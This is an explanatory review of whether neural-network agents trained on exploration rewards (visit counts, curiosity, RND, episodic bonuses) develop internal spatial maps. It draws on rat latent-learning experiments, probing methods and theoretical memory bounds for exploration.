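# Do Agents Trained on Exploration Rewards Learn Internal Maps?

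## What would count as a map inside an exploring agent?

A cognitive map is an internal representation of a place's layout that an animal or machine can use to find its way. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948 to explain how rats behave in mazes, and neuroscientists later linked it to particular brain cells. Researchers now ask whether artificial neural networks form such maps too. Many networks learn to move through simulated buildings without a built-in map or a component for drawing one. Some learn by trying to reach a stated destination, while others learn only from an exploration reward, which they receive for reaching places or views that are new or poorly predicted. Deciding whether exploration rewards produce a map requires both experiments and a definition of a map.

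Suppose a neural network steers a small flying camera through a simulated scan of a flat it has never entered. At every step, the network receives the current image, updates its memory and chooses a movement. It was trained in other flats, where it received a reward whenever it reached a new room. In this flat, the camera crosses the hall, looks into the kitchen, comes back and takes the other door. A habit of turning round in dead ends, together with a preference for doorways straight ahead, could produce this path, though an onlooker would readily assume that the network had a map with the kitchen marked as visited.

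Goli and colleagues (2026), in *Remember to be Curious*, built an agent of nearly this kind. Their simulated drone can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause, and each episode (one run from start to reset) lasts 1,024 steps. They trained it on scans of 800 homes with a curiosity reward, an exploration reward computed from the error of a model that predicts the agent's observations. In homes outside the training set, the drone headed for doorways and returned to junctions. In two computer-generated worlds, it had only two and three collisions in 256 steps, which Goli and colleagues took to suggest "robust internal representations of navigable space". That inference is weak, since an agent with no memory can avoid walls by reacting to what is in front of it.

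### How such an agent learns and remembers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a program computes a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the strengths of its connections) so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. This network, called the policy, turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Usually it outputs a probability for each available movement, and the agent samples a movement from those probabilities.

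Many such agents have two outputs. The actor produces the action probabilities. The critic estimates the value of the present situation, meaning the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways the episode might continue, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) sets γ to 0.99 for agents that travel to a given point. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The learning algorithm uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the agent can act without the critic once training is over. Under an exploration reward, the value of standing in a hallway depends on how much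 of the flat remains unseen, so spatial information is useful for the critic's estimates even though the actor may not use it. The actor and critic often share most of one network.

A task is partially observable when the current observation leaves out information that affects which action is best. For example, an agent exploring with a camera may see the same image on two visits to a hallway, but its best move can differ the second time because it has seen the kitchen in between. A recurrent network handles this by carrying a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and updating it with each new observation. In the agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained, the hidden state consists of 3,072 numbers, none of which the designers assigned to a position or a wall. Goli and colleagues used a transformer, a network that processes a window of recent frames directly, and added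 a running memory that, like a hidden state, carries information from older frames.

Researchers test what these numbers contain by freezing the trained network, recording its activity along many paths, and training a separate decoder, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact from that activity, such as the agent's coordinates or whether the floor two metres to its left is free. The probe's score needs a baseline, because even a recurrent network with random weights mixes past inputs into its hidden state, and a capable decoder can recover some spatial facts from the mixture. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement on an untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights that receives the observations from the same paths. If the probe does no better on the trained network, it has found no information that training added.

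### From reaction to a metric map

An exploring agent could have no memory, a full floor plan, or something in between. A reactive policy has no memory, so its action depends only on the current observation. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, a paper on rat navigation, uses the term "response strategy" for the equivalent in animals, a learned link directly from a sensation to a movement. A reactive policy can steer around furniture and head for open doors. But whenever the hall looks the same, the policy chooses the kitchen door with the same probability, even if the agent has already visited the kitchen, so the agent enters the bedroom only by chance.

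An agent that also stores the last few frames, or a couple of flags such as "just hit something" or "keep the wall on the right", can complete a turn, back out of a corner and follow the walls round a room. But once the stored frames no longer show the kitchen, the agent is no better than the reactive policy at avoiding a return to it.

Path integration reaches further into the past without storing much more. The agent keeps a running estimate of its position and heading and updates both with each movement:

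θ′ = θ + Δθ
(x′, y′) = (x + d cos θ′, y + d sin θ′)

Here θ is the heading, Δθ the latest turn, d the distance moved, and x and y the position relative to the start. An agent that keeps running totals of θ, x and y can head straight back to the start from anywhere on a level floor. *The Map's Design* (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025) describes desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* doing this after winding trips of more than 1,000 metres across bare saltpans. The method fails when errors accumulate. The paper gives the example of a squirrel that darts about to escape a predator, loses track of its heading and can no longer get back to its apple tree this way. In the flat, the straight line home may also run through a wall, and the totals don't record which rooms the camera has already seen.

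A record of visited places, which can be a list of coordinates or remembered views, lets the agent recognize the kitchen as already visited even when it enters by a different door. But a bare list doesn't include routes. If everything in sight is already on the list, the agent can't use it to work out how to get to the nearest place it hasn't visited.

A topological map records which places connect to which, without distances. An agent with such a map can search the connections for a chain of rooms that ends at an untried door on the far side of the flat, or for a detour if a door on the way is shut. Searching like this requires more than knowing some routes. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes route knowledge as a set of separate associations, each linking a place, an action and the next place. An animal with only these associations may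 miss the shortest path or fail to find a detour.

A metric map also records distances and directions. In robotics, this is usually an occupancy grid, a top-down grid that marks each cell as free or blocked. An agent with such a grid can compare the lengths of two routes, infer that the bedroom and the living room share a wall, and plan a path over floor it has never crossed.

Real cases may not fit on just one of these rungs. *Cognitive maps in the wild*, a study of howler monkeys, treats route-based maps and maps with consistent distances as two ends of a continuum. A trained network could well represent accurate distances within the room it is in, but only how places connect in the rest of the flat. The order of the rungs is also loose, since a list of remembered views doesn't require path integration.

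A designer can also build the grid into the agent and have a mapping module fill it in, which makes it an explicit map. The harder cases are implicit maps, where general-purpose network activity holds information about the layout of a place that can guide action there.

### The rats that learned without food

The idea that exploration produces an internal map comes from a dispute about how rats learn mazes. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theory in psychology was that practice strengthened links between stimuli and responses, such as a junction and a turn, until the rat ran the maze as a chain of these links. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recall the usual comparison for this theory, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Theorists who held that reward strengthens the links would expect rats to learn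 little about a maze where they found no reward.

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, while another first found food there on the seventh. The second group kept making many wrong turns until then, but right after their first meal in the maze, their errors fell steeply to about the first group's level.

Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger experiment of the same type in 1930. The chart in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* shows results for three groups of hungry rats over 22 days. One group found food every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. The always-fed rats got steadily faster, and the never-fed rats improved little. According to *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, the third group caught up with the always-fed rats once food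 appeared and even outpaced them. These rats had evidently learned something about the maze during the ten days of finding no food there. Psychologists call this latent learning, because it doesn't show in the animal's behavior until a reward gives it a reason to use what it learned.

The result is stronger evidence against the reward theory than for any particular kind of map. The rats ran the same maze from the same start to the same end, so they only needed to have learned which turns were dead ends. Even the "unrewarded" rats may have had some reward, since *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the never-fed rats to the small reward of getting out of the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats merely got used to confinement, while others explored the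 maze for five days in trials that ended at the still empty food place. The type of exposure significantly affected how fast the rats learned once there was food.

An exploring network is only partly like Tolman's rats, because an exploration reward is still a reward. Anything the network retains about the kitchen's position is latent with respect to a later errand there, but not with respect to exploration, where it may have helped earn reward all along.

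Tolman looked for stronger evidence in shortcuts. In his sunburst maze, 56 rats learned a winding, elevated path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and watched whether the rats would choose a new one leading directly to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts. The original design was also flawed because the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have chosen the right path by heading for the lamp.

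### Three definitions of a map

In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Tolman defined cognitive maps broadly. They could be narrow and strip-like, with little more than one path to the goal, or comprehensive enough to still work when the starting point changes. Most later writers read the paper as an early theory of mental representation. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading projects later psychology onto Tolman and badly distorts the text's meaning.

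John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel found Tolman's notion of a map too loose, and in 1978 they published a much stricter one in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. Their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), distinguishes maps from two simpler strategies. In guidance, the animal approaches a cue or keeps a certain distance from it ("go to the light"). In orientation, it makes a fixed movement in response to a cue ("turn right at the corner"). A map is a set of places joined by the distances and directions between them. The animal forms it while exploring, and stores a cue's location at once rather than through repetition. It can then use the map to travel between places by any available route, even to places it cannot perceive. O'Keefe and Nadel located this system in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The hippocampus contains place cells, which are neurons that are active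 when the animal is at a particular spot.

Their theory also explains why animals explore. O'Keefe (1994) explains in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* that animals build maps out of curiosity, without any present need. An animal in a strange place searches for a stored representation of it and finds none, and this mismatch triggers exploration. The mapping system therefore drives the animal to explore. Designers instead reward a trained agent for exploring, and whether it develops a mapping system in response is an open question.

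Wijmans and colleagues define a map more loosely, as a spatial representation of the environment that supports intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts. They contrast this with O'Keefe and Nadel's definition, which they read as requiring that the agent can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting from, and that the brain uses specific cells to do this. They acknowledge that their agents do not meet the full requirement. A sensor gave these agents their position relative to the start at every step, so they did not have to work it out themselves.

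Requiring particular cells is of little help for artificial networks, because a network has no hippocampus and units that resemble place cells might have no influence on where the agent goes. The behavioural half of the strict definition carries over much better. The looser definition is workable, but its example is too permissive, because an ant that walks straight home from a winding trip takes a kind of shortcut using path integration alone. *Navigation outside of the box*, a review of animal navigation, excludes such cases by requiring that the animal correct its course after an experimenter moves it, without relying solely on mechanisms such as path integration.

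### Knowing one building and mapping a new one

A network can hold spatial knowledge in its weights or in its hidden state. The weights change during training and then stay fixed, while the hidden state changes at every step and, in most of these experiments, starts empty in each episode. A network that has trained for long enough in one building can store its layout in the weights. To map an unfamiliar building, it has to accumulate the information in its hidden state as it moves.

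Wijmans and colleagues showed that an agent can navigate well without needing to build a map as it moves. They trained an agent in a single building, using coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. It learned nearly perfect shortest paths and reached its goal every time in that building, but never in a new one. In the training building, the agent's position and goal together determined the best move, so the task was no longer partially observable and the network didn't need to gather information along the way.

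Knowledge in the weights can also be tied closely to the tasks that produced it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) adapted the rat experiments to test networks. Their agents trained in a fixed set of grid mazes, each with 20 objects, and saw only a window of five by five squares. In every maze, 15 objects served as destinations during training, while the agents passed the other five many times but were never sent to them. When later sent to these five, the agents did poorly. They did significantly better when the experimenters supplied records of relevant past episodes as extra input, though still far worse than on familiar destinations. Lampinen and colleagues explain that training does not reward storing a route to a goal that is never set. The finding shows that a network can pass an object many times without becoming able to go there on request, but it does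 not transfer directly to agents trained on exploration rewards, because these agents trained on destinations.

Good exploration of the training buildings is thus poor evidence that an agent forms a map on the spot. The drone that Goli and colleagues trained took 110 million steps in 800 homes, or roughly 130 full episodes per home, which gave it ample opportunity to store something about each one in its weights. Only tests in buildings the network has never entered can separate this stored knowledge from a map formed on the spot, and even there the weights contribute. Homes resemble one another, so a network trained on hundreds of corridors can respond to one wall as if a second ran parallel to it, without having recorded a second wall.

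### Present, caused by the reward, used by the policy

Suppose a network explores an unfamiliar flat well, and a probe can reconstruct a fairly accurate floor plan from its hidden state. This is evidence that the network contains spatial information. Readers may also infer two further claims from this result, but each needs its own evidence.

Comparing a trained agent with an untrained one can show that training affected the layout information in its hidden state, but not that the exploration reward was the cause. Many agents also learn to predict or reconstruct their observations, and some receive their coordinates as input. An agent that explores widely also observes more of the flat, and its hidden state may contain more of the layout for that reason alone. To attribute the information to the reward, researchers have to compare networks that had the same experience but different training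 signals.

The other requirement is that the policy uses the information. The floor plan might serve only the critic, or it might be an unused by-product. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For instance, they could alter the hidden state so that the probe classifies the kitchen as unvisited. If the policy relies on that record, the camera should turn back towards the kitchen. If the camera carries on to the bedroom as before, either the policy does not use the record or the researchers have changed a copy that the policy does not use.

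## What does an exploration reward pay for, and what spatial information does training supply?

An exploration reward depends on how much the agent's current place or view differs from a record of earlier ones. The record can be a table of visit counts, the weights of a network that predicts images, or a list of stored views. Its contents, and whether the program clears it between episodes, determine whether the agent can get more reward by remembering where it has been.

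### Counting places

The simplest version, the first-visit reward, is 1 when the agent enters a place for the first time in the current episode and 0 at every other step:

rₜ = 1 if Nₑ(sₜ) = 1, otherwise 0

Here sₜ is the place at step t, and Nₑ is the number of visits to it in this episode, including the present one. The total over an episode is the number of different places visited, so an agent earns most by maximizing coverage, the share of the environment that it has visited or seen. The count bonus uses visits since the start of training instead, and shrinks with each one:

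rₜ = 1/√N(sₜ)

Both rewards need a rule for deciding whether the agent is in the same place at two different moments. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a program that counted images would treat almost every frame as new. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two rewards in simple game maps and avoided this problem by counting the agent's true (x, y) position.

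### Paying for failed predictions

A curiosity reward needs no coordinates. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced the best-known one, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). An encoder turns each observation s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action came between them. Training on this task pushes the encoder to keep what the agent's actions can change and to drop things like leaves moving in the wind. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error becomes the reward:

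rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The hat marks the prediction, and η sets the scale. In a nine-room level of the game Doom, agents trained on this reward alone crossed the whole map many times.

Prediction errors shrink as the forward model learns, except where the outcome is random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching a screen full of static forever. They also saw a version of this problem in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rewarded for forward-model errors kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the model could never predict which room the agent would end up in.

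Their alternative, Random Network Distillation (RND), uses a prediction task with a fixed answer. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and a second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for each observation x:

rₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ) − f(xₜ)‖²

RND's prediction error is small for observations similar to ones the agent has seen often. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) points out that if the input is just the agent's row and column in a grid, RND behaves like a soft visit count.

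Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove exactly what an ideal predictor's surprise contains:

E[−log p(sₜ | hₜ)] = I(sₜ; θ | hₜ) + H(sₜ | hₜ, θ)

Here hₜ is the history so far, and θ is the unknown facts about the environment, such as a building's layout. The first term on the right is the information the new state gives about θ. The second is the randomness that would remain even if θ were known. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a reward based only on information gain converges to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment, whereas a reward based on prediction error may not.

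In a building where nothing moves and the agent's controls are reliable, the randomness term is small, so an ideal predictor's surprise would be a good measure of what is still unknown about the layout. The ICM forward model is far from ideal because it receives only the last few frames. In a new flat, it may fail to predict the kitchen behind a door that the agent has already passed through five times. *Remember to be Curious* calls the rewards that result from such errors "false novelty rewards".

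### Lifelong and episodic novelty

Lifelong novelty is how new something is compared with everything seen in training, while episodic novelty compares it only with what has been seen in the current episode. The choice between them matters a lot, as a small example shows.

In a hypothetical row of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, an agent with a panoramic camera starts each episode in room 3 and moves one room per step. Late in training, it has visited every room 10,000 times. The count bonus is now 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in any room and falls only to 0.0099995 on the next visit to the same room. Ten steps of pacing between rooms 3 and 4 therefore yield about 0.10, the same as ten steps that cover all five rooms. Under the first-visit reward, the pacing agent gets 2 and the touring agent gets 5 in every episode, no matter how late in training.

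Programs often rescale a shrinking reward. Burda and colleagues, for instance, divide theirs by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. This would restore the size of the count bonus, but a repeat visit would still earn 99.995 per cent as much as the visit before it. The count bonus gives the agent little reason to avoid repeats within an episode except at the start of training, when a room's first visit earns 1 and its second earns 0.71.

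Suppose the agent has gone left to room 1 and come back to room 3. The camera shows the same view as at the start, but only rooms 4 and 5 can still earn a first-visit reward. A reactive policy chooses left or right with the same probabilities as before. An agent that remembers that it has already gone left can continue right and collect all five rewards in six moves. The first-visit reward therefore continues to reward memory of where the agent has been in the episode, while the count bonus stops doing so once the counts are high. However, the agent only needs to remember that it has already gone left, which is far less information than a map contains.

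Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, built an episodic reward that works from images:

b = α(β − C(M, e))

Here e is a compressed version of the current image, and M is the list of compressed images stored so far in the episode. C is a score between 0 and 1 from a comparator network, which learns from the agent's own experience to judge whether two views lie within a few steps of each other. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a view close to a stored one can lower the agent's reward by up to 0.5, and a view far from all of them can raise it by up to 0.5. The program stores only views whose bonus exceeds a threshold, and it empties the list when the episode ends.

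In randomly generated mazes with no other reward, these agents scored 475 on a measure of the area covered. Agents trained with ICM scored 72, lower than the 191 scored by agents with no exploration reward. The ICM agents had learned to keep firing their weapon, which changed the image they saw, but they also did poorly in a version without the fire action, scoring 87 against 217 for agents with no exploration reward. Savinov and colleagues suspect that ICM agents get stuck near walls with varied textures, where a single movement can change the view most. Agents rewarded for each new grid cell they entered, as determined by their true coordinates, scored 796.

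*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) replaces the stored list with a running summary of the features seen so far in the episode:

bₜ = φ(sₜ)ᵀ [Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ φ(sₜ)

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. If the features only label which room the agent is in, the formula reduces to 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits to that room. With λ = 0.1, the rewards for the first three visits are 10, 0.91 and 0.48. With learned features, the reward is also lower for a view that is similar, but not identical, to earlier ones.

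Lifelong counts cause another problem when the building changes between episodes. Henaff and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal through a series of rooms, adding one of the two count-based rewards, and varied the number of maps. The scores are average rewards, and a score near 1 means the agent almost always reached the goal.

| Number of training maps | With lifelong count bonus | With first-visit reward |
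|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A visit to the top-left corner of one map lowers the lifelong reward for the top-left corner of every other map, even though those corners may contain quite different things. The result reverses in a single fixed map with several corridors, where the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the first-visit reward 0.10. The agent can earn the same first-visit reward in any corridor in every episode, so it has no incentive to try a different one next time. *ELEMENT* (2024) notes that the reward for lifelong novelty also vanishes, which discourages the agent from returning to familiar places it hasn't fully explored. Episodic novelty encourages such returns, so the method rewards both kinds. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that episodic rewards that compare views by similarity tend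 to be too high for random or uninformative views while little is in memory.

A fading reward can also undo what an agent has learned. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent with a curiosity reward on the first level of Super Mario Bros, then on the third, where it got stuck at a hard spot. Almost no reward was left in the part it could reach, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97. Spatial memory could decay in the same way, so probing only the final network might miss memory that an earlier version had.

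### Spreading time evenly

State-entropy maximization scores a policy's behaviour as a whole. If p(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in place s, the quantity to maximize is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

In the five-room corridor, spending equal time in every room gives an entropy of log 5, about 1.61, and staying in one room gives 0. When visits are averaged over many episodes and the agent can see which state it is in, a policy without memory can reach the maximum. Within a single episode, however, a theorem on history-dependent exploration shows that memory can help.

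A camera doesn't show the true state. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied the obvious substitute, which is to maximize the entropy of the observations, H(X). (POMDP is the formal name for a partially observable task.) If all five rooms look identical, H(X) is 0 whatever the agent does, and the objective cannot distinguish a tour from standing still. The opposite error is possible too. Suppose a screen in room 3 shows one of eight pictures at random. An agent that never leaves then gets log 8, or about 2.08, which is more than it would get for touring five plain rooms that look different. Zamboni and colleagues prove a bound that corrects for this:

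H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S)

The last term is the randomness of the image when the place is known. For the agent in front of the screen, it is also 2.08, so the guaranteed state entropy is 0.

*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) instead has the agent maximize entropy over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the true state given the observations so far. In a building, a belief about the agent's position is a spatial representation, so this method supplies part of what the agent would otherwise have to develop.

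An agent that perfectly maximizes an exploration reward need not seek the most informative experience. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off, while the other keeps a display of random digits and colours running. In episodes of 64 steps or more, all policies that maximize the paper's count bonus choose the random display. Policies that maximize a surprise reward choose it too. The machine is artificial, and an unfurnished maze has nothing like its random display, but a flat with varied wallpaper and a television has plenty of novelty that reveals little about how its rooms connect.

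### What "without explicit spatial representations" leaves in

An experiment can leave out any built-in map and still supply most of the information needed to make one.

Training supplies spatial information most directly through the policy's inputs. Wijmans and colleagues trained goal-reaching agents that received their position at every step. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies on 20 rewards for exploration and other self-directed behaviour. The flies' policies received the body's forward and turning speeds. A network that receives these speeds only has to learn to add them up to perform path integration.

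The reward can also carry spatial information that the policy never receives as input. Savinov and colleagues rewarded agents for new grid cells, so an agent that saw two different views of the same cell earned only one reward. This can teach a network with memory to treat both views as one place. The drone in *Remember to be Curious* gets its reward from a 3D reconstruction, which the training program builds from the camera's true position and depth images.

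Pretrained visual features are easier to overlook. The same drone's policy uses DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, whose features may already carry cues to depth and room type. If a probe finds information about walls in the policy's activity, some of that information may come from DINOv2.

When steps and turns have a fixed size, as the drone's do, a network can also track its position from its past actions, without a motion sensor. The drone's policy receives each past action as an image of the camera rays that the intended movement would produce. A position calculated this way becomes wrong after a collision, because the drone stops but the input still records a forward step.

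Finally, a designer may give the policy a map or a memory structured like one. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) does this for a simulated legged robot, whose spatial memory builds up a persistent map of the maze. Its success shows that a network can learn to fill such a memory, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose hidden state would come to contain a map.

These routes give a checklist for judging how strictly an experiment meets the condition. The table applies it to three experiments.

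| Question | Pathak and colleagues | Savinov and colleagues | *Remember to be Curious* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy receive position, heading or speed? | No | No | No |
| Does it receive its past actions? | No | No | Yes, as camera rays |
| Does the reward use true position, depth or a map? | No | No | Yes, all three |
| Does the policy use pretrained visual features? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the policy have a map-shaped memory? | No, a recurrent one | No, it has no memory | No, a transformer with a running memory |
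| Does it explore new layouts without further training? | Not tested in Doom | Yes | Yes |

In the strictest experiment, the first five answers would be no, the last would be yes, and the policy would have a general-purpose memory. None of the three meets all these conditions. How much a failure matters depends on the claim. If the reward is based on true position, researchers could still find an implicit map in the policy, but this weakens the claim that seeking novelty was enough to produce one. Giving the policy its position as an input is more damaging, because a probe that recovers the agent's coordinates may only be reading back that input.

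### Which network would hold the map?

An agent trained on curiosity usually has several networks, and only the actor chooses its movements. Kutscher and colleagues gave the actor and the critic separate recurrent networks, so the actor could not use a floor plan held in the critic's hidden state. In Pathak and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic shared one recurrent layer of 256 units, so either might use a floor plan held there. Their forward model has no memory beyond its input of four frames. It could store the layout of a fixed training map in its weights, but it could not record the layout of a new map during an episode.

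The agents that Savinov and colleagues trained are the clearest case of spatial knowledge outside the policy. Their reward module stores distinct views and has a comparator that tells which views are a few steps apart. Together, the stored views and the comparator come close to a topological map. The policy has no memory, and Savinov and colleagues leave making it "aware of memory" to future work. Elmoznino and colleagues use a separate sequence model with frozen weights, which can accumulate knowledge of the environment by predicting what comes next from the episode so far. The policy learns from rewards calculated from those predictions.

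Other designs link the parts more closely. *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has the policy, the forward model and the inverse model share one feature extractor, so learning to predict also shapes what the policy receives. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) calculates its curiosity reward inside a world model, a network that learns to predict observations through a recurrent internal state:

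rₜ = α D_KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ))

The formula measures how much the new observation oₜ changes the model's estimate of the hidden situation zₜ, given its recurrent state hₜ. Policies in these designs usually take that same internal state as input. If the state contained a map, the map might have come from training the model to predict, and the curiosity reward might have affected only which places the agent saw.

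Where the parts are separate, the reward can still shape the policy's memory through training. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this arrangement with an elliptical episodic bonus calculated from the current observation alone, not the hidden state. Their agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it after each wrong step sent them back. Adding the bonus to the reward for success raised the success rate of one memory design from 17 to 63 per cent, but raised that of the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, only from 14 to 17 per cent. For agents without memory, it fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. The effect of the bonus thus depended on what the network could retain. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not examine whether the bonus changed what the hidden states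 contained.

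## Does exploring well require a map?

The best possible explorer usually needs some memory, but it may need very little, and that memory need not be a map. What it must remember depends on the shape of the building, what the agent can sense, and whether its score covers a single episode or an average over many. Researchers have worked out this memory requirement for several simplified settings.

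### One episode or the average of many

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish two versions of state-entropy maximization:

E∞(π) = H(mean of dₕ over all episodes)
E(π) = mean of H(dₕ) over all episodes

Here π is the policy, h is one episode, dₕ is the share of the episode's steps that the agent spends in each place, and H is the entropy. The first version averages the visits over infinitely many episodes and then computes the entropy. The second computes the entropy for each episode separately.

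Memory brings no advantage under the first version. For any policy with memory, there is a policy that depends only on the current place and time step and chooses each action equally often at each place and time step. Both policies produce the same average visits and therefore the same entropy.

Memory can help under the second version, as an example with two rooms shows. The agent starts between the rooms and has just enough steps to tour both once. Without memory, it can only toss a coin each time it stands in the middle. With a fair coin, it tours the left room twice in a quarter of episodes, the right room twice in another quarter, and both rooms in half. (Mutti and colleagues call the three outcomes equally likely, but a fair coin would not make them so.) If we count only which room the agent is in, an episode that covers both has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and an episode spent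 in one room has an entropy of 0. The coin-tossing agent therefore averages 0.35 per episode. Over many episodes it still spends half its time in each room, so it gets the full 0.69 under the first version. One bit of memory, recording which room it has already toured, raises the average per episode to 0.69.

Theorem 4.2 of the paper generalizes this to any environment with a finite number of places and an agent that always sees where it is. No matter how an episode begins, some deterministic policy with memory can finish it as well as any policy could, and a memoryless policy can at best match that. Memoryless policies do strictly worse whenever the best of them have to act at random in the current place, as the coin-tossing agent does in the middle (Corollary 4.3).

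The "memoryless" policies in the theorem may use a clock, and in the two-room example a clock could replace the bit. The agent could go left at the first step and right at half-time. A clock is not enough when movements sometimes fail, because the agent can no longer infer from the time where it has been. Mutti and colleagues also tested a three-place task called River Swim, in which the far end is hard to reach. Only the policy with memory balanced its visits to the other places after reaching the far end. An agent that remembers only its last few places would do worse in this task than one with full memory, unless those places went back to the start of the episode. In a three-place version of the two-room example, remembering the current place and the previous one is enough.

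These agents need to remember where they have been. The layout stays the same in every episode, so the policy's weights can store it, and the agents never have to work out their position. The theorem therefore shows that the agents need memory within a single episode, but not that they need to build a map as they go.

Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The direct method treats each possible history as a separate situation. Three places and 10 steps give at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete histories, but 100 places and 1,000 steps give up to 10²⁰⁰⁰.

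An agent can remember less if it accepts less than the optimal reward. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat and Mutný, 2023) studies rewards with diminishing returns, such as coverage, where a place is worth less once the agent has visited similar ones. For rewards of this type, *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs policies whose decisions depend on only about log H selected past places, where H is the number of steps in an episode (for 1,024 steps, log₂ H is 10). But the guarantee is loose, because the reward may fall short of the optimum by a factor that also grows with log H.

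### Mazes in which every room looks the same

Computer scientists have measured in bits how much memory exploration requires. They describe a building as a graph, with places as nodes and passages as edges, and number the exits at each place. In the most restrictive models, the places have no labels, so an agent cannot tell whether it has been somewhere before. It senses how many exits there are and, in most of these models, which one it came in by. It must visit the whole building, whatever the layout and however the exits are numbered.

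Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, trace this work to Claude Shannon, who built a mechanical mouse that explored a five-by-five maze. Lothar Budach later proved that no machine with a fixed, finite memory can explore every maze, even though his mazes lie on a square grid and their exits are labelled with compass directions. *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton* gives a sharper result for unlabelled places with numbered exits. For any robot with K internal states, there is a layout of at most K + 1 places that the robot cannot fully explore, and this layout can be drawn on paper without any passages crossing.

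The same paper calculates how much memory a robot needs to explore all layouts in which any two places are at most D passages apart and no place has more than d exits. The robot needs on the order of D log d bits. This amount is also enough, because the robot can store the exits it took on its current path, search everything within D + 1 passages of the start, and backtrack along the stored path. Its memory then contains only one path through the building, not how the rest fits together.

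Omer Reingold's *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space* (2004) gives an algorithm for exploring n places with about log n bits of memory. The places can again be unlabelled, but the agent must be able to use every passage in both directions. Reingold's *On expander graphs and connectivity in small space* compares this to the memory needed to store the name of a single place. The agent follows a fixed sequence of turns, each counted from the exit it came in by, and never has to recognize anything. This is consistent with the D log d result, because a layout with those limits can have on the order of d to the power D places, and the logarithm of that number is D log d.

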